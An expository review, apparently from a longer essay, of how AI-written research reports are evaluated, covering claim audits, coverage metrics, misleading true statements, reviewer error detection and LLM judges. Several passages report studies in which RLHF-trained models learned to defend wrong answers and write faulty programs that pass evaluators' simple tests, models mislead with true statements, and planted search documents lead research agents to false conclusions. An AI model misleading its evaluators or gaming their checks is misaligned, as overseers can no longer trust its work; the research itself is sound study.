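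The reviewers gave the same grade 24 percent of the time and were within one point of each other 67 percent of the time. Picking grades at random would give 20 and 52 percent. Schultz's grades were 0.94 points higher on average, which explains some of the disagreement. But the two also ranked the tools differently, with Codex first by a small margin for Anderson-Frey and last for Schultz.

Schultz's role is a further complication, because the tools were covering the same topic as his own review. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that he may have been too close to the subject. Four of the ten headings came from concerns raised in his review, so a tool that followed instructions would have written about things he considered important.

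Schultz also compared direct quotations with the original articles. He checked both of NotebookLM's quotations and those in the first two sections of Claude's synthesis, while Codex quoted nothing. One of NotebookLM's quotations came from a referee's comment instead of the article it named, and the other had the wrong page number. Claude quoted extensively, and every quotation that Schultz checked was accurate.

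The quotation check doesn't match the veracity ratings well. Both of NotebookLM's quotations failed the check, but Schultz gave it 4.2 for veracity, almost the same as Claude. Codex had no quotations, and received Schultz's lowest veracity score and Anderson-Frey's highest. Two quotations are far too few to grade a text of 3,600 words, and nobody audited all the other claims one by one. The evidence that the syntheses were accurate is therefore mainly the opinion of two experts.

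Those experts also found errors that checking citations would miss. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist. Several of the 102 articles support this claim, but the original 1968 definition was warm, *dry* air above a moist layer. All three tools exaggerated how far researchers agree, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus" although its instructions forbade calling anything a consensus without evidence. None recognised that Spain lies on the path of air travelling from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume comes from.

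A report can pass a claim-by-claim audit and still be poor or misleading in at least three ways. It can say only what is safe and obvious, leave out the decisive evidence, or arrange true statements so that they suggest something false.

### Safe and obvious claims

Suppose a couple ask whether to fix their mortgage rate for five years. A report could tell them that interest rates go up and down, that a fixed rate makes payments predictable, and that some lenders charge fees. Every claim would pass an audit, but the report wouldn't help them decide.

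Al Kalbani and colleagues think something similar happened with the Spanish plume. Their instructions penalised unsupported statements but didn't reward well-founded interpretation, which they think made the reports cautious. They tried only one set of instructions and ran each tool once, so the low scores for insight may reflect the instructions as much as the tools.

Training models to be more accurate can also make their answers less complete. Developers sometimes reward factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported by evidence. An answer with a single correct claim gets a perfect score, and it is much easier to write than one with fifty claims and no mistakes. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reported that when training no longer rewarded completeness, answers became concise and factual but left out relevant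 information.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer each question ten times, then trained it on the most precise answer. Average precision rose from 45 to 56 percent, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

An answer can also be long and accurate but irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

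To prevent both problems, Chen and colleagues gave the next stage of training a reward with three parts:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first part rewards precision. The second part rewards detail. The third part rewards relevance and general quality, with W equal to 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third parts count.

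They then tried different combinations. In the last column, another LLM judge, GPT-4o, compares each trained model's answers with the original model's:

| What the training rewarded | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
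| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make these answers less detailed. The formula helps explain this, because a single true claim earns 1/2 while fifty true claims out of fifty earn 50/51, so even the precision part of the reward favours making more true claims. But the judge's assessment of the answers fell, and rewarding detail lowered it further. Chen and colleagues found that general, less relevant facts had inflated both precision and detail. Adding the reward for relevance largely solved the problem and lowered precision by less than two points. No human readers took part, so the training may mostly have taught the model to write what LLM judges rate highly.

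Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce such methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They trained the same Llama model with five methods, including Meta's, and found almost no improvement over the original model. They gave Meta's method only a tenth of the published amount of training, so their result doesn't show that the method fails.

Precision can be misleading. One of the five, FAITH, had the highest precision of all the models on biographies, at 37 percent, but it made an average of only 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6 for the original model. It had learned from short answers to quiz-like questions.

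Amatya and colleagues also found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of the long answers. Leaving these claims out lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the method and the task. The original model lost 7 points on biographies and 13 on other questions, so training can't be the only cause of the padding. These figures are upper limits, because the LLM that filtered out irrelevant claims also removed many that human checkers considered relevant.

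### Missing evidence

A report for someone buying a flat might give the correct price, floor area and train times but leave out that the building needs a new roof, which the owners will have to pay for. An audit of the report's claims would find no errors.

Measuring omissions requires a list of what the report should have said, and for most questions no complete list exists. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoided this problem by asking models to explain strategic decisions in Formula 1 races. Timing data record every pit stop, tyre change and finishing position, so a program can list the facts a good explanation should cover.

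Santillana tested six models in three languages. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 was the most precise, at 89 percent, but stated only 46 percent of the relevant facts and came last on a combined score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least precise, at 82 percent, but covered 84 percent of the facts and came first. In English, though, these two models had the highest precision and the highest combined scores. More precise answers therefore aren't always less complete, but you can't tell from precision alone how complete an answer is.

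When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact they could support, their average coverage in English fell from 60 to 47 percent.

Counting missing facts treats them all as equally important. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) weights them instead. Its method searches for documents on the question and extracts a list of facts from them. An LLM judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for how central it is to the topic. These two ratings determine the fact's weight.

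weighted coverage = total weight of the facts that the answer states ÷ total weight of all the facts on the list

Suppose the roof has a weight of 1, and the price, floor area and train times have a weight of 0.2 each. The report on the flat states all of these facts except the one about the roof, so its unweighted coverage is 75 percent. Its weighted coverage is 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5 percent.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that language models do substantially better on precision than on coverage. Their unweighted results support this for biographies and for one of their two sets of general questions, where GPT-4o mini had 33 percent precision and 7 percent coverage. On the other set, three of the six models had higher coverage than precision.

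The method can count an omission only if its own search finds the missing fact. A person or an LLM judge must also decide how much each fact matters, which brings back some of the overall judgement that audits are meant to avoid.

### True statements that suggest something false

"The town lowered its speed limit in May. Road deaths fell by a fifth that year." Both sentences could be true even if the entire drop came before May, but most readers would conclude that the new limit caused it.

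Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie to find out whether automatic checkers notice this kind of deception. They started with 1,303 accurate summaries of television episodes and literary texts, and changed each one in three steps:

1. GPT-4o mini split the summary into separate events in chronological order.
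2. A program shuffled the events by a set amount.
3. GPT-4o mini wrote a new text by adding one event at a time, as if each had happened after the one before.

In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The altered version puts her going out with John first, so it seems to have provoked Mike's violence.

The amount of shuffling is the share of pairs of events in the wrong order. Five events make ten pairs, so moving the last event to the front puts four pairs, or 40 percent, in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues made four versions of each summary. The version that was easiest to detect had 80 to 90 percent of pairs in the wrong order, and the hardest had 5 to 15 percent. Two people checked 200 of the altered texts and found that nearly all contained the same events as the original but had a different meaning.

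The checkers scored the accurate and altered texts against the original episode or book. The results below are averages over the four levels of difficulty. A result of 100 means a checker always scored the accurate text higher than the altered one, and 50 means it did no better than guessing.

| Checker | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | each fact separately | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | each sentence separately | 56.6 |
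| GPT-4o mini | the whole text | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | each fact, and the order of events | 65.3 |

FactScore, which works like a typical claim audit, did no better than guessing. It used the same model as the whole-text judge, GPT-4o mini, so the 14-point gap between them comes from the method. This is some evidence in favour of overall judgement, although the whole-text judge's score of 64 is still poor. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

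Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to fix the problem. It separates events from descriptions, checks each one, and then compares the order of the correct events with their order in the source:

score = share of facts that are events × accuracy of events × share of event pairs in the right order + share of facts that are descriptions × accuracy of descriptions

For example, a text might contain six events and four descriptions, all accurate, but put 60 percent of the event pairs in the wrong order. Checking each fact separately gives it a perfect score, while DoveScore gives it 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.64. But in the test, DoveScore was only one point better than the whole-text judge on average, and slightly worse on the hardest texts.

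The altered texts arguably do contain false claims, since "the violence followed the outing" is false, and an auditor who listed that claim would catch it. The weakness is therefore in how these audits split up a text, and they could in principle also extract claims about order and cause. Unlike the stories in MontageLie, research reports seldom describe events strictly in order, but their explanations often depend on what came first, as with the speed limit.

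Later work has found that models mislead with true statements even when not told to. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 models sets of six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an organisation with a goal, such as enrolling more families in an insurance plan.

When given a goal, the models still included 98.9 percent of the favourable facts and 98.5 percent of the unfavourable ones. But they put favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones about 11 percentage points more often than without one, and all 12 models described the facts in more flattering terms. In one neutral summary, a family's maximum yearly costs of $8,900 were described as a "high out-of-pocket limit", while in the version meant to increase enrolment they were "just $8,900". That version also included an unsupported claim that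 the plan's restrictions kept premiums low, which an audit would have caught.

Giannouris and colleagues then showed two people 50 pairs of summaries, half with the largest measured distortion and half with the smallest, along with the full list of facts. They picked the summary written with a goal as the one that gave too favourable an impression in 56 percent of judgements on the high-distortion pairs, compared with 14 percent on the low-distortion pairs. Readers can therefore notice the distortion being measured, at least in extreme cases and when they have all the facts. Someone reading only the summary would be less likely to notice it.

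Human writers mislead in similar ways. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public messages, found that most misleading ones rely on techniques such as unsupported inference, exaggeration, omission or missing context rather than outright fabrication. Training models on people's preferences may encourage them to mislead this way, since *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that such training was associated with more "paltering", or misleading people with true statements.

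An LLM judge that reads all of a report's claims together may still miss that accurate claims are misleading. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), all 14 models tested drew unsupported conclusions from true but selectively arranged posts, and an LLM judge often accepted those conclusions.

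## Whether readers notice errors when they rate a whole report

People who trust the overall rating and people who trust the audit disagree first about whether readers notice errors. If readers notice a report's errors and mark it down for them, the overall rating already reflects much of what an audit would find. If they don't, a good rating is weak evidence that the claims are sound.

Readers can notice an error without lowering their overall rating of a report. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, senior physicians compared LLM-drafted summaries of hospital stays with physician-written ones, after residents had edited both. They found more made-up details in the LLM's summaries but rated the two kinds equally for overall quality. That may have been reasonable, since most of the made-up details were minor and the LLM's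 summaries were more complete. But someone who saw only the overall ratings wouldn't know that the LLM's summaries contained more made-up details.

### Votes on answers with citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from the public on AI search tools. Users asked their own questions and compared two answers blind. For about 800 of the conversations, an LLM paired each claim with its citation and decided whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The team added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. A positive coefficient means answers with more citations of that kind tended to win.

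Zhao and colleagues ran a similar analysis on SciArena, where the voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, with contradicting ones |
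| Contradicting citations | no significant effect | counted with irrelevant ones |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. Under a standard model for such comparisons, a one-unit advantage in either kind of citation raises an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 57 percent. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users. Some of the irrelevant citations they examined led to pages on loosely related subjects, and others were attached to claims that went slightly beyond the source. Users would have had to read the cited page to notice either problem.

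Some of this effect may come from length, since users preferred longer answers and longer answers have room for more citations of every kind. The lack of a significant effect for contradicting citations also doesn't mean that users ignored them. If contradictions are rare, 800 conversations may contain too few to reveal a modest penalty.

The SciArena researchers favoured answers whose citations held up, so their votes reflect a little of what an audit would find. The effect is small: a one-unit disadvantage on bad citations lowers an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to 46 percent. The votes also don't prove that the researchers noticed the bad citations. A carelessly written answer may also be vague or badly organised, and they may have marked it down for that.

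Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which the voter had picked a winner. They measured the variety of an answer's citations with Shannon entropy:

variety = −sum of p × log₂(p) over all cited sources

Here p is the share of the answer's citations that go to one source. Four citations of the same paper give a variety of 0, while four citations of four different papers give 2.

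An answer's chance of winning was 1.8 percentage points higher when its advantage in variety was one standard deviation greater, but 3.5 points lower when its advantage in number of citations was one standard deviation greater. Zhao and colleagues had found that the number of citations had a small positive effect, but Hou and colleagues held variety, length and content constant. The effect probably became negative because, when variety stays the same, extra citations are more likely to repeat sources that the answer already cites.

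A reader can see how many citations an answer has, and how varied they are, without opening any of them. Neither the number nor the variety measures accuracy.

Using ResearchQA, a second set of questions on scientific topics, Hou and colleagues came closer to testing whether readers notice errors. A pool of 31 PhD-level annotators produced 169 usable comparisons. In some answers, a numbered citation had no entry in the reference list, or the list had an entry that the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points, about half the size of the 21.4-point benefit from greater length. The annotators evidently disliked this flaw, which they could find by comparing the answer's text with its reference list.

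### Errors planted in manuscripts

Votes can't show what share of errors readers miss, because nobody knows how many errors the answers contained. Medical journals have sent their own reviewers manuscripts with planted errors to measure what share the reviewers miss.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16 percent found none.

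*What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers, which gave similar results. The reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, they found an average of 2.6 to about 3 of the major errors, depending on the paper.

At these rates, most readers will notice something wrong in a report with many errors, but most will miss the error in a report with only one. If a reader has a one in four chance of noticing any given error, the chance of missing all of eight errors is about 10 percent (0.75⁸), while the chance of missing a single error is 75 percent, even if it changes the conclusion. An overall rating can therefore be useful for detecting a report full of mistakes and still be a poor test of one that is mostly right. The actual share of reviewers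 who found nothing, 16 percent, is higher than 10 percent, probably because some reviewers read much less carefully than others.

The trials also recorded the reviewers' verdicts. In the larger one, some reviewers took a short course on reviewing before their second paper. They found about three major errors in it, compared with 2.1 for reviewers without training, and more of them recommended rejection (92 and 84 percent in the two trained groups, compared with 76 percent). This suggests that finding more errors lowers the overall judgement. But six months later, the trained reviewers no longer found more errors than the untrained ones.

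Godlee and colleagues found that reviewers' verdicts can also change when the number of errors they find stays about the same. They removed the authors' names from some copies of a paper. Reviewers of those copies found about as many weaknesses as other reviewers did, but their odds of recommending rejection were half as high. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.3 to 1.0 (no difference), so chance could just barely explain the result.

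Neither trial sent other reviewers a clean copy of the same paper, so it is impossible to say how many rejections were due to the planted errors. Some reviewers might have rejected the clean copy too.

### Reviewers who had to check

The nearest equivalent for AI-written text is *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 short machine-learning papers. Volunteer reviewers, mostly PhD students, wrote 282 reviews of 140 of them. They had each paper's code, logs and raw output, and were required to check its claims against these. They then rated each paper from 0 to 10, where 6 is good enough to accept, and flagged any breach of research integrity, such as a fabricated result.

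| Overall rating | Reviews | Reviews that flagged a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 88 | 10.2% |
| 6 | 50 | 2.0% |

Only one of the 50 most favourable reviews flagged a breach, and these reviewers' overall ratings and audits were clearly correlated. But the same person produced both, so either could have influenced the other. A reviewer who finds an invented result will probably lower the rating, but one who already dislikes a paper may also search its code more thoroughly.

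Nobody planted these errors, so the number that reviewers missed is unknown, but they seem to have missed some. The 39 flagged papers received only 47 flags in total, so at least 31 of them were flagged by just one reviewer. Some of those papers had no other reviewer, but others did. Three reviewers rated one paper 6, 6 and 4, and only one of them raised integrity concerns about the material behind it.

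Doctors who were responsible for the finished text also did fairly well at noticing errors in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one made-up detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. A single error is very little evidence, but unlike someone choosing between two answers, these physicians had a reason to check each statement.

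The studies can be compared by who the readers were and what they would have had to do to find the flaw:

| Study | Readers | Flaw | How to find it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miroyan and colleagues | the public | irrelevant citations | open the source | answers won more often |
| Zhao and colleagues | researchers | irrelevant or contradicting citations | open the source | answers won slightly less often |
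| Hou and colleagues | annotators at PhD level | citations that don't match the reference list | look at the page | answers won less often |
| Godlee and colleagues | medical reviewers | planted weaknesses | think through the study | found about a quarter |
| *FARS* | machine-learning reviewers | integrity breaches | compare the paper with its code and logs | rarely flagged in favourable reviews |

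Expertise helps explain why researchers penalised bad citations in SciArena while the public rewarded them in Search Arena. But expertise isn't enough, because the *BMJ*'s reviewers were also experts and still missed errors. Access to the sources isn't enough either. Experts in LitReview Arena could open the cited papers, but they agreed only slightly more often than chance on which draft had better support.

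A flaw on the page is easier to catch when a reader can see it at a glance, as with a missing reference. The weaknesses in the *BMJ* manuscripts were also on the page, but to find them a reviewer had to work out what a sound study would have done differently. The *FARS* reviewers had expertise, sources and an instruction to use them, so we can't tell from their results which of the three mattered most. The instruction probably mattered a good deal, because readers seldom check code or sources unless asked. But the instruction also turned their reading into a partial audit, so the results are poor evidence about readers who only give a rating.

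### The halo effect

Even when readers score accuracy separately, their impression of the rest of the report may influence that score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after studying army officers' ratings of their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings were more closely correlated than he thought the real qualities could be, which suggested that an officer's general opinion of a man influenced every score.

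Thorndike's evidence was correlational, but in 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested directly whether liking someone changes how people rate his other traits. They showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke English with a foreign accent and was warm in one interview and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students generally denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. Telling readers not to be swayed by a report's style may therefore do little good, because they may not know when it is swaying them.

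For research reports, a halo effect would mean that readers' sub-scores move together more than the qualities themselves do:

halo = correlation between two sub-scores − correlation between the same two qualities measured separately

Suppose readers rate 100 reports for clarity and accuracy, and the two scores correlate at 0.7. A different panel then rates only clarity, and a claim audit measures accuracy. If those two measurements correlate at 0.2, the gap of 0.5 suggests a halo effect, though some of it could come from noise in the audit.

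The existing data cover only half of this comparison. In *FARS*, the overall rating correlated at 0.74 with the score for contribution, 0.65 with soundness and 0.45 with presentation. Presentation evidently didn't determine the other ratings, though it might have under a very strong halo effect. But an overall rating is supposed to reflect its parts, so some correlation would exist even without a halo effect. In LitReview Arena, systems ranked almost identically on every question, which could mean either that experts' general impressions influenced their answers or that good systems are good at most things.

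An experiment like Nisbett and Wilson's would be more convincing. Researchers could write two versions of a report with the same claims and citations, one polished and one clumsy, and have a separate group of readers rate the accuracy of each. A higher accuracy score for the polished version would suggest a halo effect. They could also plant errors without changing the writing style and measure how far the overall rating falls.

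### Training on approval

Errors that readers miss also matter for how models learn. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people approve of wrong answers that look right, this process rewards the first model for producing them.

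*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice a model's errors on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

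The team trained the question-answering model in two ways, once on judgements of similar arguments and once on general preferences between chatbot answers. The table gives the evaluators' results before and after training:

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
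| Questions, trained on chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their answers, but barely more of the answers were correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

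In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train the model on. They had noticed that evaluators usually ran only two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests they had. Training on any simple check, including one used in an audit, could have the same effect. For example, a research agent rewarded for citing relevant pages could learn to do that without making sure the pages support its claims.

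These models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had tight time limits. An expert with a whole afternoon would make fewer mistakes. But readers who rate a whole report often have less time for each claim than Wen and colleagues' evaluators had for each answer. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study took about 16 minutes per report, which is about 20 seconds per claim if a report contains 50 claims.

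*Machine Bullshit* found misleading use of true statements after similar training, which is some reason to think the problem isn't confined to those two tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-written research could contain more errors than comparable human research, even after human review. Training on human feedback selects for work that looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors are the kind they tend to miss. Reviewers may also have to check a lot of AI-written work quickly. This is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement of error rates in research reports.

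If the argument is right, ratings become less informative about accuracy the more developers use them for training. An agent's overall rating could rise from one version to the next while its claims got no more accurate. Detecting this would require a check that had not been used in training.

### LLM judges

LLM judges share some of these weaknesses. Hou and colleagues gave four open-weight models the pairs of answers that people had compared, but didn't give the models access to the sources. On ResearchQA, the models didn't penalize citations that failed to match the reference list as strongly as people did.

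The judges react to some errors. When Hou and colleagues put wrong years in the reference list or shuffled the words in its titles, all four models became 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer the altered answer. They penalised future years less than wrong past years, although a reader can tell that a future date is impossible without looking anything up. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that links led to the wrong papers, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points.

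Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, found that GPT-4.1 picked the better of two research reports 92 percent of the time. The "better" report was the one another LLM had given a higher score using a rubric, after people had removed cases they completely disagreed with. A judge could therefore do well on this test without noticing any false claims.

LLMs find many more errors when someone asks them to look. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found a much smaller share, but they reviewed different papers with different planted errors. GPT-5.5 also made about 51 comments per paper, and Litvak didn't check how many were wrong.

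All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of the study's preregistration and a statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. None of the systems flagged that the paper might have left out other measures.

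## How far a claim audit can be trusted

If readers miss most errors, someone has to check the claims separately. An audit helps only if the auditor judges the claims correctly and the share that passes is a good measure of the report's quality. People who prefer overall ratings doubt that either condition is met.

### How accurate auditors are

For their benchmark, DeepFact, Huang and colleagues measured how well experts check claims in their own specialty. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. Each proposed six research questions on a topic where they had published as first author. Research agents wrote a report on each question, and the specialist chose the three they felt most confident checking.

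A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the team already knew. The true ones were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that the team had confirmed against the cited source. The false ones were sentences from the reports that the team had altered to imitate real model errors, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The specialists knew they had to pass hidden tests to get full pay, but not which claims were the tests.

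The specialists got 60.8 percent right, which corresponds to 87 of the benchmark's 143 test claims. Since 120 of the claims were false, an auditor who rejected everything would have scored 84 percent. Only 23 claims were true, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 errors were false claims they accepted. The test was harder than ordinary auditing because the team had designed the errors to be plausible, but the result still shows that an expert's verdict on a difficult claim can't be treated as final.

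Huang and colleagues' solution, which they call audit-then-score, treats every verdict as provisional:

1. Experts give a verdict on each claim and record their reasons.
2. An AI fact-checker examines the same claims. Where it disagrees with the current verdict, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An expert compares the two sets of reasons and keeps the verdict with the better evidence.
4. The team updates the benchmark, and only then scores the fact-checker against it.
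5. A stronger fact-checker starts the next round.

| Round | Fact-checker | Experts' accuracy on test claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The experts weighed the fact-checker's verdicts rather than simply deferring to them. In round 1, the fact-checker was right about 40 test claims that the experts had got wrong, and they accepted 32 of those corrections. It was wrong about 23 claims that they had got right, and they kept their own verdicts on 19. But both were wrong about another 16 claims, and none of those verdicts improved. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from looking at a disputed claim twice, whoever disputes it.

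Supporters of audits can fairly reply that experts are much better at settling a dispute over evidence than at finding the evidence on their own. But this takes a lot of expert time. The benchmark took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, an average of at least 25 minutes per claim.

Automated checkers are cheaper, but the choice of checker can matter more than the quality of the report. Huang and colleagues ran several on the same 621 claims, about 61 percent of which the benchmark labels as supported. The last column is a calculation from their published results, and gives the share of claims that each checker would pass:

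| Checker (all using GPT-4.1) | Supported claims that it passes | Passed claims that are supported | Resulting audit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 40.6% | 76.3% | 33% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 88.2% | 85.7% | 63% |
| GPT-Researcher | 98.9% | 66.7% | 91% |

SAFE reads only search snippets, and checkers of this kind often reject a claim when their search fails. GPT-Researcher, a research agent repurposed as a checker, tends to accept any source on roughly the right topic. The same set of claims could therefore score 33 or 91 percent, depending on the checker, which may be one reason benchmarks disagree about the same product.

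DeepFact-Eval comes closest to the right total and agrees with 83.4 percent of the individual labels, or 87.2 percent when it uses GPT-5. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because its own challenges helped determine the labels. With GPT-4.1 it costs $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to 21 cents per claim, but accuracy falls to 76.3 percent.

### Claims that are supported but false

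An audit that checks whether sources support a report's claims can be accurate and still pass a false claim if the source is wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a bad source can mislead a research agent. For each of 100 questions from DeepResearch Bench, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. The documents looked like papers, news articles, blogs or posts from institutions with different levels of authority. The team inserted them into the results that the agents' search tools returned, rather than publishing them online.

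No report adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7 percent did with one. The judge counted only reports that endorsed the conclusion, not ones that mentioned or rejected it. The rate was almost the same whether the document appeared near the top or the bottom of the search results. The team didn't measure how often agents find such documents on the real web, so 54.7 percent is the risk once an agent has found one.

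An audit that only checks whether sources support a report's claims would miss these errors, so the best response is to check whether the claims are true by searching for other evidence. Zhu and colleagues kept only the planted documents that each of five models with web search recognised as misleading, so the models' perfect record overstates how well they detect such documents. But three of the five models also ran the open-source agents, which shows that models can adopt a false conclusion while writing a report even though they would reject it if asked to check it.

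Zhu and colleagues also had a second agent verify and correct the finished reports claim by claim. Fewer reports then contained the false conclusion, but some still did. The second agent used the same model as the first and could find the same planted document. A different model with different sources might do better. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that a verifier can miss an error it shares with the writer, and that failing to refute a claim doesn't prove it.

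### Real numbers from the wrong place

Suppose an agent tests a small model and a large one, and its paper reports the small model's score, 91.2 percent, as the large model's. A checker that searches the agent's files for "91.2" will find it and pass the claim.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that papers written by AI agents often misattribute numbers. They hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in submissions from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each tackled 15 open research problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. A check that only looks for the number anywhere in those files would accept 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers.

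Their own checker uses the words around a number to work out which result the number describes, then tests whether that result fits better than nearby decoys. Human annotators could trace 78 of 85 labelled claims that it certified (92 percent) to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims it evaluated. Among those it didn't certify, annotators could trace 57 percent in one sample and 72 percent in another. An auditor who treated "not verified" as "false" would therefore reject more good claims than bad ones.

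An LLM given the same evidence as the strict checker recognised more of the traceable numbers, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using both, and sending claims that the strict checker can't certify to a person.

The data come from experiments, where the agent's own files are the source. The same mistake is possible with web pages, since a table of unemployment rates may contain the right figure for the wrong year or country. An auditor has to check both that the number is on the page and what it describes.

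### Counting every claim equally

Even if every verdict is right, the audit score gives a trivial claim the same weight as a crucial one. For example, a report with ten sentences, each containing two facts, might advise a school to replace its boiler with a heat pump. Three of the facts are wrong, each in a different sentence. One of them is how long the pump takes to pay for itself, and the recommendation depends on it.

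The table shows what happens if the agent corrects that figure, or instead leaves it alone and adds five true sentences about the history of heating:

| Version of the report | Score by sentence | Score by fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7/10 = 70% | 17/20 = 85% |
| Payback time corrected | 8/10 = 80% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Five true but irrelevant sentences added | 12/15 = 80% | 27/30 = 90% |

Padding the report raises its score exactly as much as correcting its most important error. Scores from audits with different counting rules also aren't comparable. Splitting sentences into individual facts raises the original score by 15 points with no change to the report. Huang and colleagues count whole sentences because automatic splitting introduces errors, but a writer can then raise the score by putting each fact in a separate sentence.

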